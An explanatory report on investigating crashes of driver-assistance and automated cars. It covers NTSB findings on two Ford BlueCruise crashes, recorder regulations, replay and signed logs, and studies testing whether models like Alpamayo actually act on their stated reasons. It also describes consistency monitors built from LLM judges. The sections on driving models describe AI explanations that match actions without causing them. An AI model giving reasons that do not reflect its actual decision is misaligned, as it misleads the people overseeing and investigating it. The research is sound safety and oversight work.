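The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, killing their drivers. Both crashes happened at night, and neither the Mach-E drivers nor the software braked or steered away.

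Each Ford had several sources of data, which worked with mixed success.

| Source | What Ford designed it to keep or send | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Speed, pedals and steering for 5 seconds before the crash | Recorded | Recorded |
| Driver-monitoring module | Direction of the driver's gaze for 5 seconds before the crash, and one photo | Recorded | Recorded |
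| BlueCruise module | Detected vehicles and warnings from 2 seconds before the crash, and six small images | Nothing | Recorded |
| Continuous transmissions to Ford | Speed and BlueCruise status, once a second | Ended 5½ minutes before the crash | Nothing from that trip |
| Transmissions about driver alerts | Gaze, alerts and speed | Ended 6 seconds before the crash | Ended 23 seconds before the crash |

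In the Philadelphia crash, the BlueCruise module held the most useful evidence about the software. Two seconds before impact, it listed a moving vehicle ahead and to the right, apparently a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact it listed no vehicle, though the nearest stopped car was about 50 metres away when that period began. At 0.4 seconds it listed a stationary vehicle with a confidence of 0, but automatic emergency braking required a confidence of 5.

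These entries show that the software failed to recognise the car in time, but not why. Ford told the NTSB that darkness, high speed, a stationary target and other vehicles' manoeuvres all make recognition harder, and most of these conditions were present in both crashes.

In San Antonio, the same module saved no data, so investigators could not tell whether any sensor had detected the Honda. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, and investigators never found out why the data was missing. Data from the airbag module showed only that automatic emergency braking was switched on and that the car had not requested it.

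Investigators could explain part of the cars' behaviour without a recorder. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for vehicles it has never detected moving. Ford chose this rule because the sensors might mistake signs or bridges for stopped cars and make the car brake unnecessarily. People wrote the rule, so Ford could tell investigators about it.

A stored label can also be wrong. In Philadelphia, the driver-monitoring software recorded with high confidence that the driver was attentive, but its photo showed her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person in a similar car look at a phone in that position, the software classified the gaze as directed at the windshield. The NTSB concluded that the driver had probably been using her phone. It named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause in both crashes.

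### The recording rules the NTSB wants

Police could read the airbag modules on their own, but Ford had to decrypt the other two and needed a supplier's special tool for one of them. Without Ford's help, investigators could not even have established that BlueCruise was on.

Ford also did not learn of the San Antonio crash until two weeks afterwards, from a post on an owners' forum, or of the Philadelphia crash until a month afterwards, from the NTSB. The data its cars transmitted did not include whether an airbag had deployed. By the end of 2025 Ford had reported 35 driver assistance crashes to NHTSA and Tesla had reported 2,439. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes from data transmitted by the car, while Ford learned of at most two that way. Some of the gap in reported crashes therefore probably comes from how the companies find out about them.

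The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with driver assistance to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. It also recommended that the cars record, at a minimum, whether the system was available, whether it was engaged or had blocked an attempt to engage it, what alerts it gave, and any faults. The NTSB first asked for such recording requirements in 2017. NHTSA planned to begin work on a rule in 2024, then dropped the plan in 2025.

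The recommended fields would show whether the software was driving and whether it warned the driver. They do not include detected objects, the planned trajectory or camera images, so a recorder that stored only the minimum would not have shown whether the car in San Antonio detected the Honda.

### Event data recorders

Nearly all new cars have an event data recorder, which is usually part of the airbag module. It keeps overwriting a few seconds of data in temporary memory. The term for this in the UN rules published on EUR-Lex is "capture". When the car's motion changes suddenly, the recorder saves the data in that memory.

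The US rule, 49 CFR Part 563, sets standards for data recorders in cars but does not require cars to have one. It used to require 5 seconds of data before a crash, with two samples a second. In December 2024 NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds and ten samples a second. The main fields describe the car's motion and the driver's inputs, and none of them covers driving automation. The European Union has required recorders in all new passenger cars since July 2024. According to the NTSB, these recorders must also store the state of safety systems such as automatic braking and lane steering.

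These recorders are suited to collisions but almost useless for near-misses. In the hypothetical near-miss at the crossing, nothing jolts the car, so the recorder would soon overwrite the data.

### The UN and Chinese recorders for automated driving

The main purpose of the UN's data storage system for automated driving is to establish whether a person or the software was driving. The first version, in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping, records the time of each activation and deactivation, each request for the driver to take over, and the start and end of each emergency manoeuvre. The software version running at each event must also be identifiable. A note in the regulation suggests space for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

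A newer draft, UN Regulation 185, covers automated driving systems in general. UN News (2026) lists a recorder among the equipment the regulation requires. According to the *DSSAD guidance document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the recorder is meant to log when the system is switched on or off, when the car leaves the conditions the system was designed for, and how the system falls back to a safe state. It is also meant to store the vehicle's motion and sensor information around a collision or other trigger.

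In April 2026 the UN's recorder group agreed to make images mandatory, and a correction to the draft set the period to run from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the data must also be readable through an interface that follows a public standard. This requirement would address the problem in the Ford cases, where investigators depended on the manufacturer to decrypt the data.

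The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The US does not belong to the 1958 agreement under which the UN issues these regulations, so the regulation would not bind the American operators whose crashes and near-misses are best documented.

Remote assistance is a likely weak point. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an April 2026 proposal notes that the draft refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. The proposal asks the UN to define remote assistance separately in the next version. In the Austin school bus case, a recorder that did not store the agent's "No" would have missed a message that may have decided what the car did.

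China has a mandatory recorder standard for automated driving, which SESEC, a European standards office in China, identifies as GB 44497-2024. The standard requires a record when the automated driving system requests deceleration above 5 m/s², even if there is no collision. From 1 January 2027, China will also enforce a driver assistance standard that includes data recording, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

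A braking trigger can capture many near-misses, but it would miss the one at the crossing if the model never planned to brake. A trigger could instead use time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. At 40 km/h, a pedestrian 11 metres ahead is one second away. This trigger could work even if the car did not brake, but only if something detected the pedestrian. If it used the same list of objects as the driving software, it would fail whenever that software failed to detect someone. A separate detector or a passenger's report could capture some of these near-misses. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in March 2026 the UN group was still discussing what should count as a near-miss.

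### What a replay would need

Most of these fields describe the vehicle and the status of its systems. To replay a decision, engineers have to give the model everything that could have affected that decision.

| Item | Why engineers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Another release may decide differently. The version includes the settings and the code that prepares the images. |
| Sensor frames | The model must receive the same camera, laser and radar data in the same order and with the same timing. |
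| Internal memory | A model that combines data over time may react to something it detected several seconds earlier. |
| Random seed | If the model chooses partly at random, a different seed can produce a different path. |
| Map and route | A speed limit or planned turn in the map can change the path. |
| Remote-assistance messages | An agent's answer may have changed the plan, so its content and arrival time matter. |
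| Stated reasoning | Engineers can check that the replay produces the same text, and can then alter the text to test whether it affects the path. |

The car only has to record an identifier for the model version, but the developer must keep the corresponding weights. The other items have to come from the car or the company's servers. UN Regulation 157 covers the software version, but neither it nor the US recorder rule requires the model's memory or random seed to be recorded.

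The model's memory also limits how much of a short recording is useful. Suppose a model bases each decision on the previous 5 seconds of video, and the recording begins 7 seconds before a collision. Engineers need all 5 seconds to reproduce a decision exactly, so they can reproduce only decisions from the last 2 seconds before the collision. If the recording began 30 seconds before the collision, they could reproduce decisions from the last 25 seconds. If the model's memory has no fixed length, the recorder has to save the memory itself.

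Replaying a model also requires the same images it received. Ford's six forward images in Philadelphia measured 120 by 160 pixels and were a second apart. A person can make out a car in them, but engineers could not use them to replay software that had received larger, more frequent images.

### Storing thirty seconds of video

We can roughly estimate what full camera data would require by assuming that a car has eight cameras, each taking ten frames a second. We also assume that each frame has 1,280 by 963 pixels with three bytes per pixel, the same size and colour depth as Ford's driver-monitoring photo.

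8 cameras × 10 frames per second × 30 seconds = 2,400 frames

1,280 × 963 × 3 bytes ≈ 3.7 MB per frame

2,400 × 3.7 MB ≈ 8.9 GB

At 30 frames a second, the total would be about 27 GB, and lidar, radar and higher-resolution cameras would add more. By comparison, an event data recorder that stores ten 4-byte fields ten times a second for 20 seconds needs 8 KB.

A cheap memory card can hold 8.9 GB, but keeping the latest 30 seconds at all times is harder because the car must write about 300 MB to fast memory every second. Sending one incident over a 50 Mbit/s mobile connection would take about 24 minutes, so a badly damaged car might not finish. Saving everything permanently would fill more than a terabyte an hour, so recorders save data permanently only when an event triggers them.

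Ordinary video compression could shrink the file by a factor of about 50, but it slightly changes the pixels. This might change the output of a model that was close to the boundary between braking and not braking. Lossless compression avoids this but saves much less space. A car could also compress the images before the model receives them, so that the model and the recorder get identical data.

### Why a replay does not explain a decision

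Suppose Ford had saved all of this in Philadelphia, and in a replay its software again listed no vehicle during the same second. Engineers would know that the inputs and the software were enough to produce the failure, without a loose connection or a brief hardware fault. They would still not know why the software failed, because the replay would repeat the same computation, including any neural network whose workings nobody could interpret.

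Replaying the model would let engineers run counterfactual tests on the actual incident. They could edit the frames so that the stopped car's tail lights were clearly lit, or remove the car that swerved away, and check whether the software then recognised the stopped car. If lit tail lights alone were enough, engineers would know that the lack of clear lights mattered in this crash, which is more specific than Ford's list of difficult conditions. The test could mislead them, though, if the software responded to traces of the editing.

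Changing one condition at a time can also mislead. If darkness and the other car's manoeuvre were each enough to prevent recognition, correcting only one would make no difference, and both would seem irrelevant. Engineers would have to test combinations of conditions, of which there are 16 for four conditions that are each present or absent. Each further condition doubles the number.

### The ethical black box and Audita's signed logs

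In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots and other autonomous systems, which would keep much richer records than the rules require. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the machine's internal state, so investigators could find out how and why the machine caused harm. For a modular car, the internal state could include labels and predicted paths like those in the Tempe log. An end-to-end model has fewer readable values to store, so its black box would be useful mainly for replay.

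A company facing a claim could also alter its own log. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) addresses this problem for groups of AI-controlled machines. The sender of each message signs it with a secret key and lists the earlier messages it acted on. At regular intervals, the recorder combines the messages into a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone edited any of them. The manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator all hold the fingerprint, so none of them can secretly rewrite the record.

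Audita then discards commands whose effects never reached the accident and replays the rest with changes. It gives each cause a degree of responsibility:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a smallest set of messages whose change would have prevented the outcome, and W is the set of other messages that must stay as they were for that change to prevent it. If two commands were each enough to cause an accident, both must change to prevent it, so X contains both commands, W is empty, and each command gets a score of ½. A test that removed one command at a time would identify neither as a cause, because the other would still cause the accident.

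In simulated incidents, forged entries in an unsigned log made an innocent party look responsible in all 450 trials, but the same forgeries had no effect on the signed version. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, Audita assigned no blame, while language models used as judges named someone every time, even when "none" was an option. Du and Chen have not yet tested Audita on physical robots, so these results show that the logic works when the record and the simulation are good.

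In a case like Austin, signatures would establish that the agent sent "No" and that nobody edited it later. If the car's next message listed the "No" as something it had acted on, Audita would treat that as the software's own record that the answer led to the movement. But software can list a message that didn't affect its decision, so this record has the same weakness as a model's stated reasoning. Engineers would still need to replay the decision with a different answer.

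Audita also works at the level of messages between participants, so it would treat a car driven by one end-to-end model as a single participant and could not identify which part of the model failed. Its exact replays need fixed weights, fixed seeds and deterministic software. Its conclusions about blame depend on the duties people register in advance. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only those duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

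### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Signatures and random seeds take up very little space, so there is little reason to leave them out. Full sensor frames take up more, but storing 30 seconds of them per incident seems reasonable for a robotaxi that already carries powerful computers. It is harder to justify for a cheap car with basic lane-keeping, where investigators could answer most questions from a record of detected objects, alerts and driver inputs.

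Privacy is a stronger objection to recording more. External cameras film pedestrians and homes, and Ford's system photographed its drivers' faces. Ford owners must agree to share data before they first use BlueCruise and can withdraw later while still using it, but bystanders have no such choice. Saving frames only around a trigger limits the intrusion, but a trigger sensitive enough to catch near-misses will also save many harmless events. Short retention periods would reduce the risk, as would encrypting the data so that it can be opened only for an authorised investigation.

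Companies will also object that a replay exposes their models. Tesla already argues that software versions alone would help competitors, and a model's weights are worth far more. To keep the weights private, the developer could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each release before it goes on the road, and later run the replay on its own computers under supervision. The regulator could use the fingerprint to check that the weights match the release without seeing them. The regulator should also choose which changes to test, since a company could avoid the tests most likely to reveal a fault.

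## Alpamayo and other driving models that state their reasons: does the text explain the motion?

Engineers who replay an incident can change the images or the model's stated reason, if it wrote one, and check whether the planned path changes. Researchers have run such tests on several driving models, most often on Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models whose weights NVIDIA has published. In most of these tests, the text could influence the path, though usually much less than the images did. Some models wrote text that matched the car's motion even though the meaning of the text had little effect on the path.

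### How Alpamayo produces a sentence and a path

Alpamayo-1.5, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, has about 10 billion weights and works in two steps. A language backbone takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes one sentence that gives a decision and its cause, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." A diffusion component then refines random noise into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLADriveBench* that this component uses the image information as well as the backbone's internal record of the sentence. The images can therefore shape the path without going through the sentence.

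NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the company prepared an earlier version of the model to write explanations of its driving. Some existing datasets of driving explanations described the scene without giving a reason for the manoeuvre, or cited events that happened only after the decision. For its Chain of Causation dataset, NVIDIA defined a set of driving decisions, linked each explanation to one of them, and included only the factors that motivated that decision. These labels are more useful than a general description of the street, but they explain a recorded drive, so a model could learn to write good explanations without using them to plan.

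NVIDIA also trained Alpamayo with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn high rewards more likely. One of the rewards depends on whether the planned path matches the sentence the model gives as its reason.

### Editing the text while the scene stays the same

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, edited the text that four models generated: Alpamayo-1.5, the older Alpamayo-R1, AutoVLA and ORION. AutoVLA writes its path as special tokens in the same stream as its reasons. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, then passes an internal summary to a separate planner.

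The two Alpamayo models ran on 349 recorded events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. ORION ran on 799 scenes from the public DriveLM dataset, and AutoVLA ran on both datasets. For each scene, the researchers let the model write its own text and recorded the path it produced. They then gave the model an edited version of the text, with the same images and random seed, and recorded the new path.

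They made five kinds of edit. They deleted the text, replaced it with dots and line breaks of the same length, or inserted a decision from another scene. They also negated the decision using a fixed template, so that stopping for a pedestrian became driving on because the road was clear. Finally, they had a language model rewrite the decision to make it wrong, for example by swapping left and right.

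Any change of wording can disturb a model slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For an edit T in a scene s, the paired effect is

Δ(T, s) = D(a_T, a₀) − D(a_P, a₀)

Here a₀ is the path that followed the model's own text, a_T is the path after the edit, and a_P is the path after the paraphrase. D is the average distance between corresponding waypoints on two paths. If a false sentence moved the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3 metres, the paired effect would be 0.6 metres. A longer distance doesn't mean the new path was worse.

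For scale, the researchers blanked the cameras and measured how far each model's path moved. The average for Alpamayo-1.5 was 3.28 metres. The table gives each edit's average paired effect as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Dots | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
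| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% | −1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 18% | 19% |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on the presence of normal text than on its content. This is surprising for AutoVLA, which generates its path tokens after its reasons in the same stream, so the path could easily depend on those reasons. Evidently, a design that lets the text influence the path does not guarantee that the text's meaning will influence it.

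Alpamayo-1.5 responded to meaning much more consistently. Rewriting the decisions had the largest effect, 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between text and action is weak, but blanking the cameras is an extreme change to compare against. Rewriting the decisions still moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at the end, which could determine whether the car hits a pedestrian.

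The result for deleted text may matter more to an investigator. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's sentence moved the path, on average, only 0.005 metres more than paraphrasing it did. So although a false sentence could change the path, the model usually planned much the same path with no sentence as with its own. In most scenes, the sentence probably added little to what the path component already had from the images, but it may have been decisive in a few.

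### Removing the object that the text gives as the reason

In a second test, Manalu and colleagues edited the images instead of the text. They erased objects that the model had given as reasons, such as a stopped truck, from every camera frame. The editing software also removed the objects' shadows and reflections, and the researchers discarded scenes in which traces of the object remained. They prepared 157 such objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then wrote new text and planned a new path.

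The new text no longer cited the missing object, which is good evidence that the models' stated reasons depend on what is in the images. But the paths did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this mismatch but do not report how often it occurs overall.

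If removing an object from the images changes both the text and the path, the change in the text may not have caused the change in the path. The edited images could have changed each separately. Editing the text is a better test of whether it affects the path, because the images stay the same.

### Whether the end of the path is a fair test of a nudge

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the models' unedited text described their paths. For scenes in which a model wrote that it would go left or right, they checked which side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. For Alpamayo-1.5, the typical "left" path and the typical "right" path ended 1 centimetre apart.

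That looks damning, but the end of the path is a poor measure of a brief nudge. A car that moves left around a bin and then returns to the middle of its lane ends up on neither side. A bend in the road can also hide the manoeuvre. On a gentle curve of radius R, a car that travels a distance s ends up to one side of its original heading by about

y ≈ s² / 2R

At 10 m/s, a car covers 64 metres during Alpamayo's 6.4-second trajectory. Over that distance, a curve with a radius of about 1,400 metres, which a driver would hardly notice, moves the car 1.5 metres sideways, enough to cancel a 1.5-metre nudge in the other direction.

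In an example from *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), Alpamayo-1.5 wrote "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane," and its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. But the lane curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, consistent with what the model wrote. A test based on the end of the path would have counted this as a contradiction.

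A score of 71 out of 155 is close to the 50% expected by chance. Alpamayo's sentences may have no connection with its paths, or the endpoints may mostly reflect the shape of the road, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations. The comparison with AutoVLA has a similar problem. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended 7 metres apart, so many were probably full turns, which are much easier to classify. AutoVLA also received driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could have determined both the text and the path.

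Yu and colleagues instead had people judge whether the sentences matched the paths, with the road layout in view. They collected 150 sentences with their paths from Alpamayo-1.5 in simulations built from real drives. Annotators first set aside 50 sentences that were false, unsafe or illogical. They judged that 74 of the other 100 matched the path and 26 did not. These sentences also covered braking and following other cars, so the figures are not directly comparable with those of Manalu and colleagues. But they suggest that mismatches do occur, though less often than the endpoint test indicated.

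### Questions about causes, and a test on one scene

A model might give unfaithful reasons because it cannot tell which objects matter. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 7,285 questions about which objects mattered in recorded street scenes and what would have happened if something had been different. They sorted the objects in each scene by their effect on the car. At a junction, for example, a green light may be the reason the car is moving. A pedestrian beside the crosswalk has no effect yet, but would if she stepped out. A parked car on the far side is visible but irrelevant.

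Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general vision-language models. The best, NVIDIA's general model Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, although its planned paths were the fourth most accurate of the 13. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths and came seventh on the questions. Across all the models, correct answers had almost no correlation with path error (about −0.1).

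This shows that good driving and causal understanding are poor evidence of each other. It is less informative about whether a model's stated reasons influence its own path, because the correlation compares different models. With only 13 models, a correlation of −0.1 is also compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.5. Answering quiz questions is a different task from writing one sentence while driving. Chembu and colleagues counted answers in the wrong format as errors, so a low score may partly reflect trouble following instructions.

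They also ran a more direct test, a masking probe, on one scene in which the car was accelerating straight through a green light. They replaced the model's text with five incompatible accounts: a pedestrian was approaching, the light had turned red, the car should speed up, it should turn left, or it should turn right. If the text mattered, the five paths should have spread apart. They repeated the test with the camera images, the car's motion history, or both hidden.

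Alpamayo-1.5's paths did not spread apart in any of these conditions. Another driving model, OpenREAD, responded to the text only when the images were hidden. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is "functionally decorative" with respect to action.

### Why the results for Alpamayo-1.5 differ

Manalu and colleagues found that the meaning of the text affected Alpamayo-1.5's path, but Chembu and colleagues found no such effect. The number of scenes may explain part of the difference. Manalu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of scenes, and an average effect can exist even when many of the scenes show no visible effect. Chembu and colleagues' masking probe used only one scene, so it could have missed the effect.

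A third study shows how much the scene can matter. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber ran Alpamayo-1.5 in the CARLA driving simulator. On an empty road, they replaced its sentence with one about a car ahead that required braking. After 5.9 seconds, the model had driven 20.1 metres less than with its own text. They then put a real obstacle on the road and kept inserting text that said the road was clear and the car should accelerate. With its own text, the model had always stopped.

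| Obstacle in the simulation | Crashes with the "road is clear" text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

The false text overrode the images when the obstacle was small or off to the side, but had no effect when a car filled the lane. Alpamayo's developers trained it on real images, and its vision probably works less well in CARLA, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits. They expect the direction of the effects to hold on real images. Manalu and colleagues used images in the format that Alpamayo was built for, and also found that the meaning of the text affected the path. They measured only how far the path moved, not whether the car slowed down or sped up.

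The studies may also have obtained the paths differently. In the prompts they published for their main path tests, Chembu and colleagues ask Alpamayo to write its waypoints as text. In normal use, the model's diffusion component generates the path. If the masking probe also used written waypoints, it tested a way of generating paths that the model does not normally use to drive.

In the most extreme result, five contradictory texts produced the same path even with the images and motion history hidden. Neither the choice of scene nor the influence of the images can explain this. Either the path did not depend on the text, which conflicts with the other two studies, or the inserted text never reached the part of the model that produced the path. Chembu and colleagues could check whether the text reaches that part by looking for at least one change of text that alters Alpamayo's path under their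 procedure.

Nguyen and colleagues checked their procedure by removing the model's text and reinserting it, which changed nothing in 24 experiments. They then found that inserting text about braking shortened the path and inserting text about accelerating lengthened it. This is stronger evidence than the result from one scene. Alpamayo-1.5's text can influence its path, but an investigator should not assume it did so in any particular scene.

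### Text that agrees with the path without causing it

A driving model can produce both its text and its path from the same images, so the two will often agree even if neither influences the other. AutoVLA is a likely example. In the DriveLM scenes where it stated a direction, that direction matched its path 93% of the time, yet inserting a decision from another scene hardly changed its path.

Nguyen and colleagues found a clearer case in ORION. The text agreed with the planned change in speed in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance to the obstacle. They then took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road, which shortened the planned distance by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense still shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

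ORION's text therefore had a causal effect, but not through its meaning. A person who read "slow down" in the log and watched the car slow down would have wrongly concluded that the meaning of those words caused it to slow.

Disagreement between text and motion can also be misleading. When a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, Alpamayo-1.5's text and planned speed agreed only 13% of the time. By then the model had usually slowed to a crawl, but its text still called for slowing down. The low agreement did not mean that the text was irrelevant, since the edits showed that it influenced the model's path in general.

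Studies that disturb the images face the same difficulty. According to Yu and colleagues, Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data and found that the path moved 5.3 times as far when the model's stated reason also changed as when it didn't. The change in the stated reason may have moved the path, or the disturbance may have been large enough to change both.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) formally describe an ideal model as a chain in which the images lead to a scene description, then a justification, a decision and finally a path. If each step produced the next, all the steps would be consistent. Consistency is therefore necessary for a faithful explanation, but it is not sufficient, because a model can write a consistent chain and still compute the path some other way.

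### Training models to give faithful reasons

Foutter, Gammelli, Pavone and their colleagues used this necessary condition to train a model. They first compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The training often improved the path even when the text stayed the same or got worse, so rewarding good driving did not reliably improve the stated reasons.

They then built a second model, Pinocchio, to check five pairs of steps in the chain. It estimates, for example, whether the scene description fits the images and whether the path carries out the decision. During training, the driving model received a reward of roughly

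reward = −(path error) + Σ λ log c

where c is Pinocchio's estimated probability that a pair is consistent, λ sets how much that pair counts, and the sum covers all five pairs. A smaller reward for correct formatting completed the total. The logarithm makes clear contradictions expensive. If c is 0.9, the model loses about 0.1 times λ, but if c is 0.1, it loses 2.3 times λ.

The researchers trained the driving model on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 German scenarios. With Pinocchio, all five pairs were consistent in 61.4% of the model's outputs. The figure was 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths, and 57.5% for a version whose text a language model had compared with expert explanations. The average path error was 4.32 metres with Pinocchio and 4.17 metres with the accuracy reward, which seems a small loss of accuracy for the gain in consistency.

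Google's Gemini produced the labels used to train Pinocchio and also scored the final results. Gemini usually agreed with human annotators, but the driving model may partly have learned to produce what Gemini rates highly. Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that the consistency they rewarded does not prove that the path depends on the text. Testing this would require editing the trained model's text, as Manalu and colleagues did with Alpamayo's.

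Foutter and colleagues tested the models on unfamiliar hazards by using an image generator to add fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 scenes. They then checked whether the text and the path both responded properly to the hazard. The new model succeeded in only 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo-1.5 in only 4.6%. They report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three, which could easily be chance.

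Alpamayo offers some evidence that training with rewards can give the text more influence on the path. Manalu and colleagues note that Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, while the published version of Alpamayo-R1 was not. Negating the decision in the text moved the path by 3% of the camera effect in Alpamayo-R1 and by 18% in Alpamayo-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues also found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo-1.5, but they point out that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

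A closer link between text and path also lets errors in the text affect the driving, as the crashes with the "road is clear" text show. If a model's text has no influence on the path, a false sentence is harmless on the road but useless as an explanation. Designers could try to limit how far the text can change a path when the images show an obstacle, but the text would then explain less of what the car did in those situations.

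### Checking text against the path while the car drives

Another repair leaves the model unchanged and checks each sentence against the path. Yu and colleagues built several such monitors for Alpamayo-1.5 and tested them on the 100 pairs with reliable sentences. Of those pairs, 26 were mismatches. The simplest monitor translated the sentence and the path into fixed labels and compared them. It caught only 9 of the 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms.

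The better monitors used a language model as a judge. When the judge received only the car's positions and speeds, it often mistook a bend in the road for a change of lane. When it also received the car's distance from the centre of the lane, results improved with all four judges that the researchers tried. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. Yu and colleagues summarise such results with the F₁ score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms:

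F₁ = 2 × 21 / (2 × 21 + 4 + 5) = 0.82

The monitor caught 21 mismatches, missed 5 and raised 4 false alarms. A perfect monitor would score 1. The simplest monitor scored 0.38.

The judges' speed is a problem on the road because Alpamayo produces a new plan ten times a second. One judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds. Another, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities instead of writing text and took about a tenth of a second, but it raised 22 false alarms and scored only 0.65. A car might not need to check every plan, since each one covers several seconds. Waiting for two alarms in a row reduced false alarms for one judge, but that judge then caught fewer mismatches.

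Paths that did not match their sentences were more often unsafe. Annotators judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, 10 did not match their sentences and 5 did. No consistency monitor is designed to catch those 5, or the 2 unsafe paths among the 74, because a car can do exactly what its text says and still be dangerous.

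The monitors also depend on the sentence being true, which people had to check first. They rejected a third of Alpamayo's sentences, usually because something in them did not fit the scene. Of the sentences about following another car, 40 of 52 passed, compared with only 16 of 42 about changing lanes. The researchers chose their scenes for variety, so these rates may not apply to ordinary driving.

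### What a logged sentence is worth after a crash

After a crash, people can take as long as they need to compare the model's stated reason with its planned path. Suppose Alpamayo-1.5 was driving in the near-miss at the crossing, and the log contains "pedestrian ahead, slowing" and a planned path at a constant 40 km/h. The path alone shows that the model did not plan to brake. From the stated reason, an investigator can also infer that information about the pedestrian probably reached the language backbone, which makes a total failure to detect her less likely.

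That inference is useful but uncertain, because Yu and colleagues found that 43 of 150 sentences contained a claim that the scene did not support. An investigator would therefore check the camera images before relying on the sentence. If the images show a pedestrian where the sentence describes one, the model is unlikely to have invented the pedestrian and been right by chance.

A sentence that does not mention the pedestrian is weaker evidence, because Alpamayo writes only one sentence and the path component has its own access to the images. In simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5's text did not mention a pedestrian in its lane about 24% of the time at 10 to 20 metres, and 14% of the time at closer range. The model may do better with real images, but an omission from the text does not establish that the car failed to detect someone.

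The model's stated reason is by itself weak evidence of why the car moved as it did, but an investigator can test it. Suppose the car hit a pedestrian and the logged reason was "road is clear". Engineers could replay the moment and change only the text. They would need a paraphrase of the original text as a control, and should repeat the test with other random seeds to check that the result doesn't depend on one seed.

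| Result of the replay | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The car brakes when engineers delete the sentence, but not when they paraphrase it | The false sentence contributed to the crash |
| The car brakes only when they insert a correct sentence | The model would have failed without the false sentence, though a correct one could have prevented the crash |
| The car does not brake with any text | The text probably made no difference, and the fault lies in how the model used the images |

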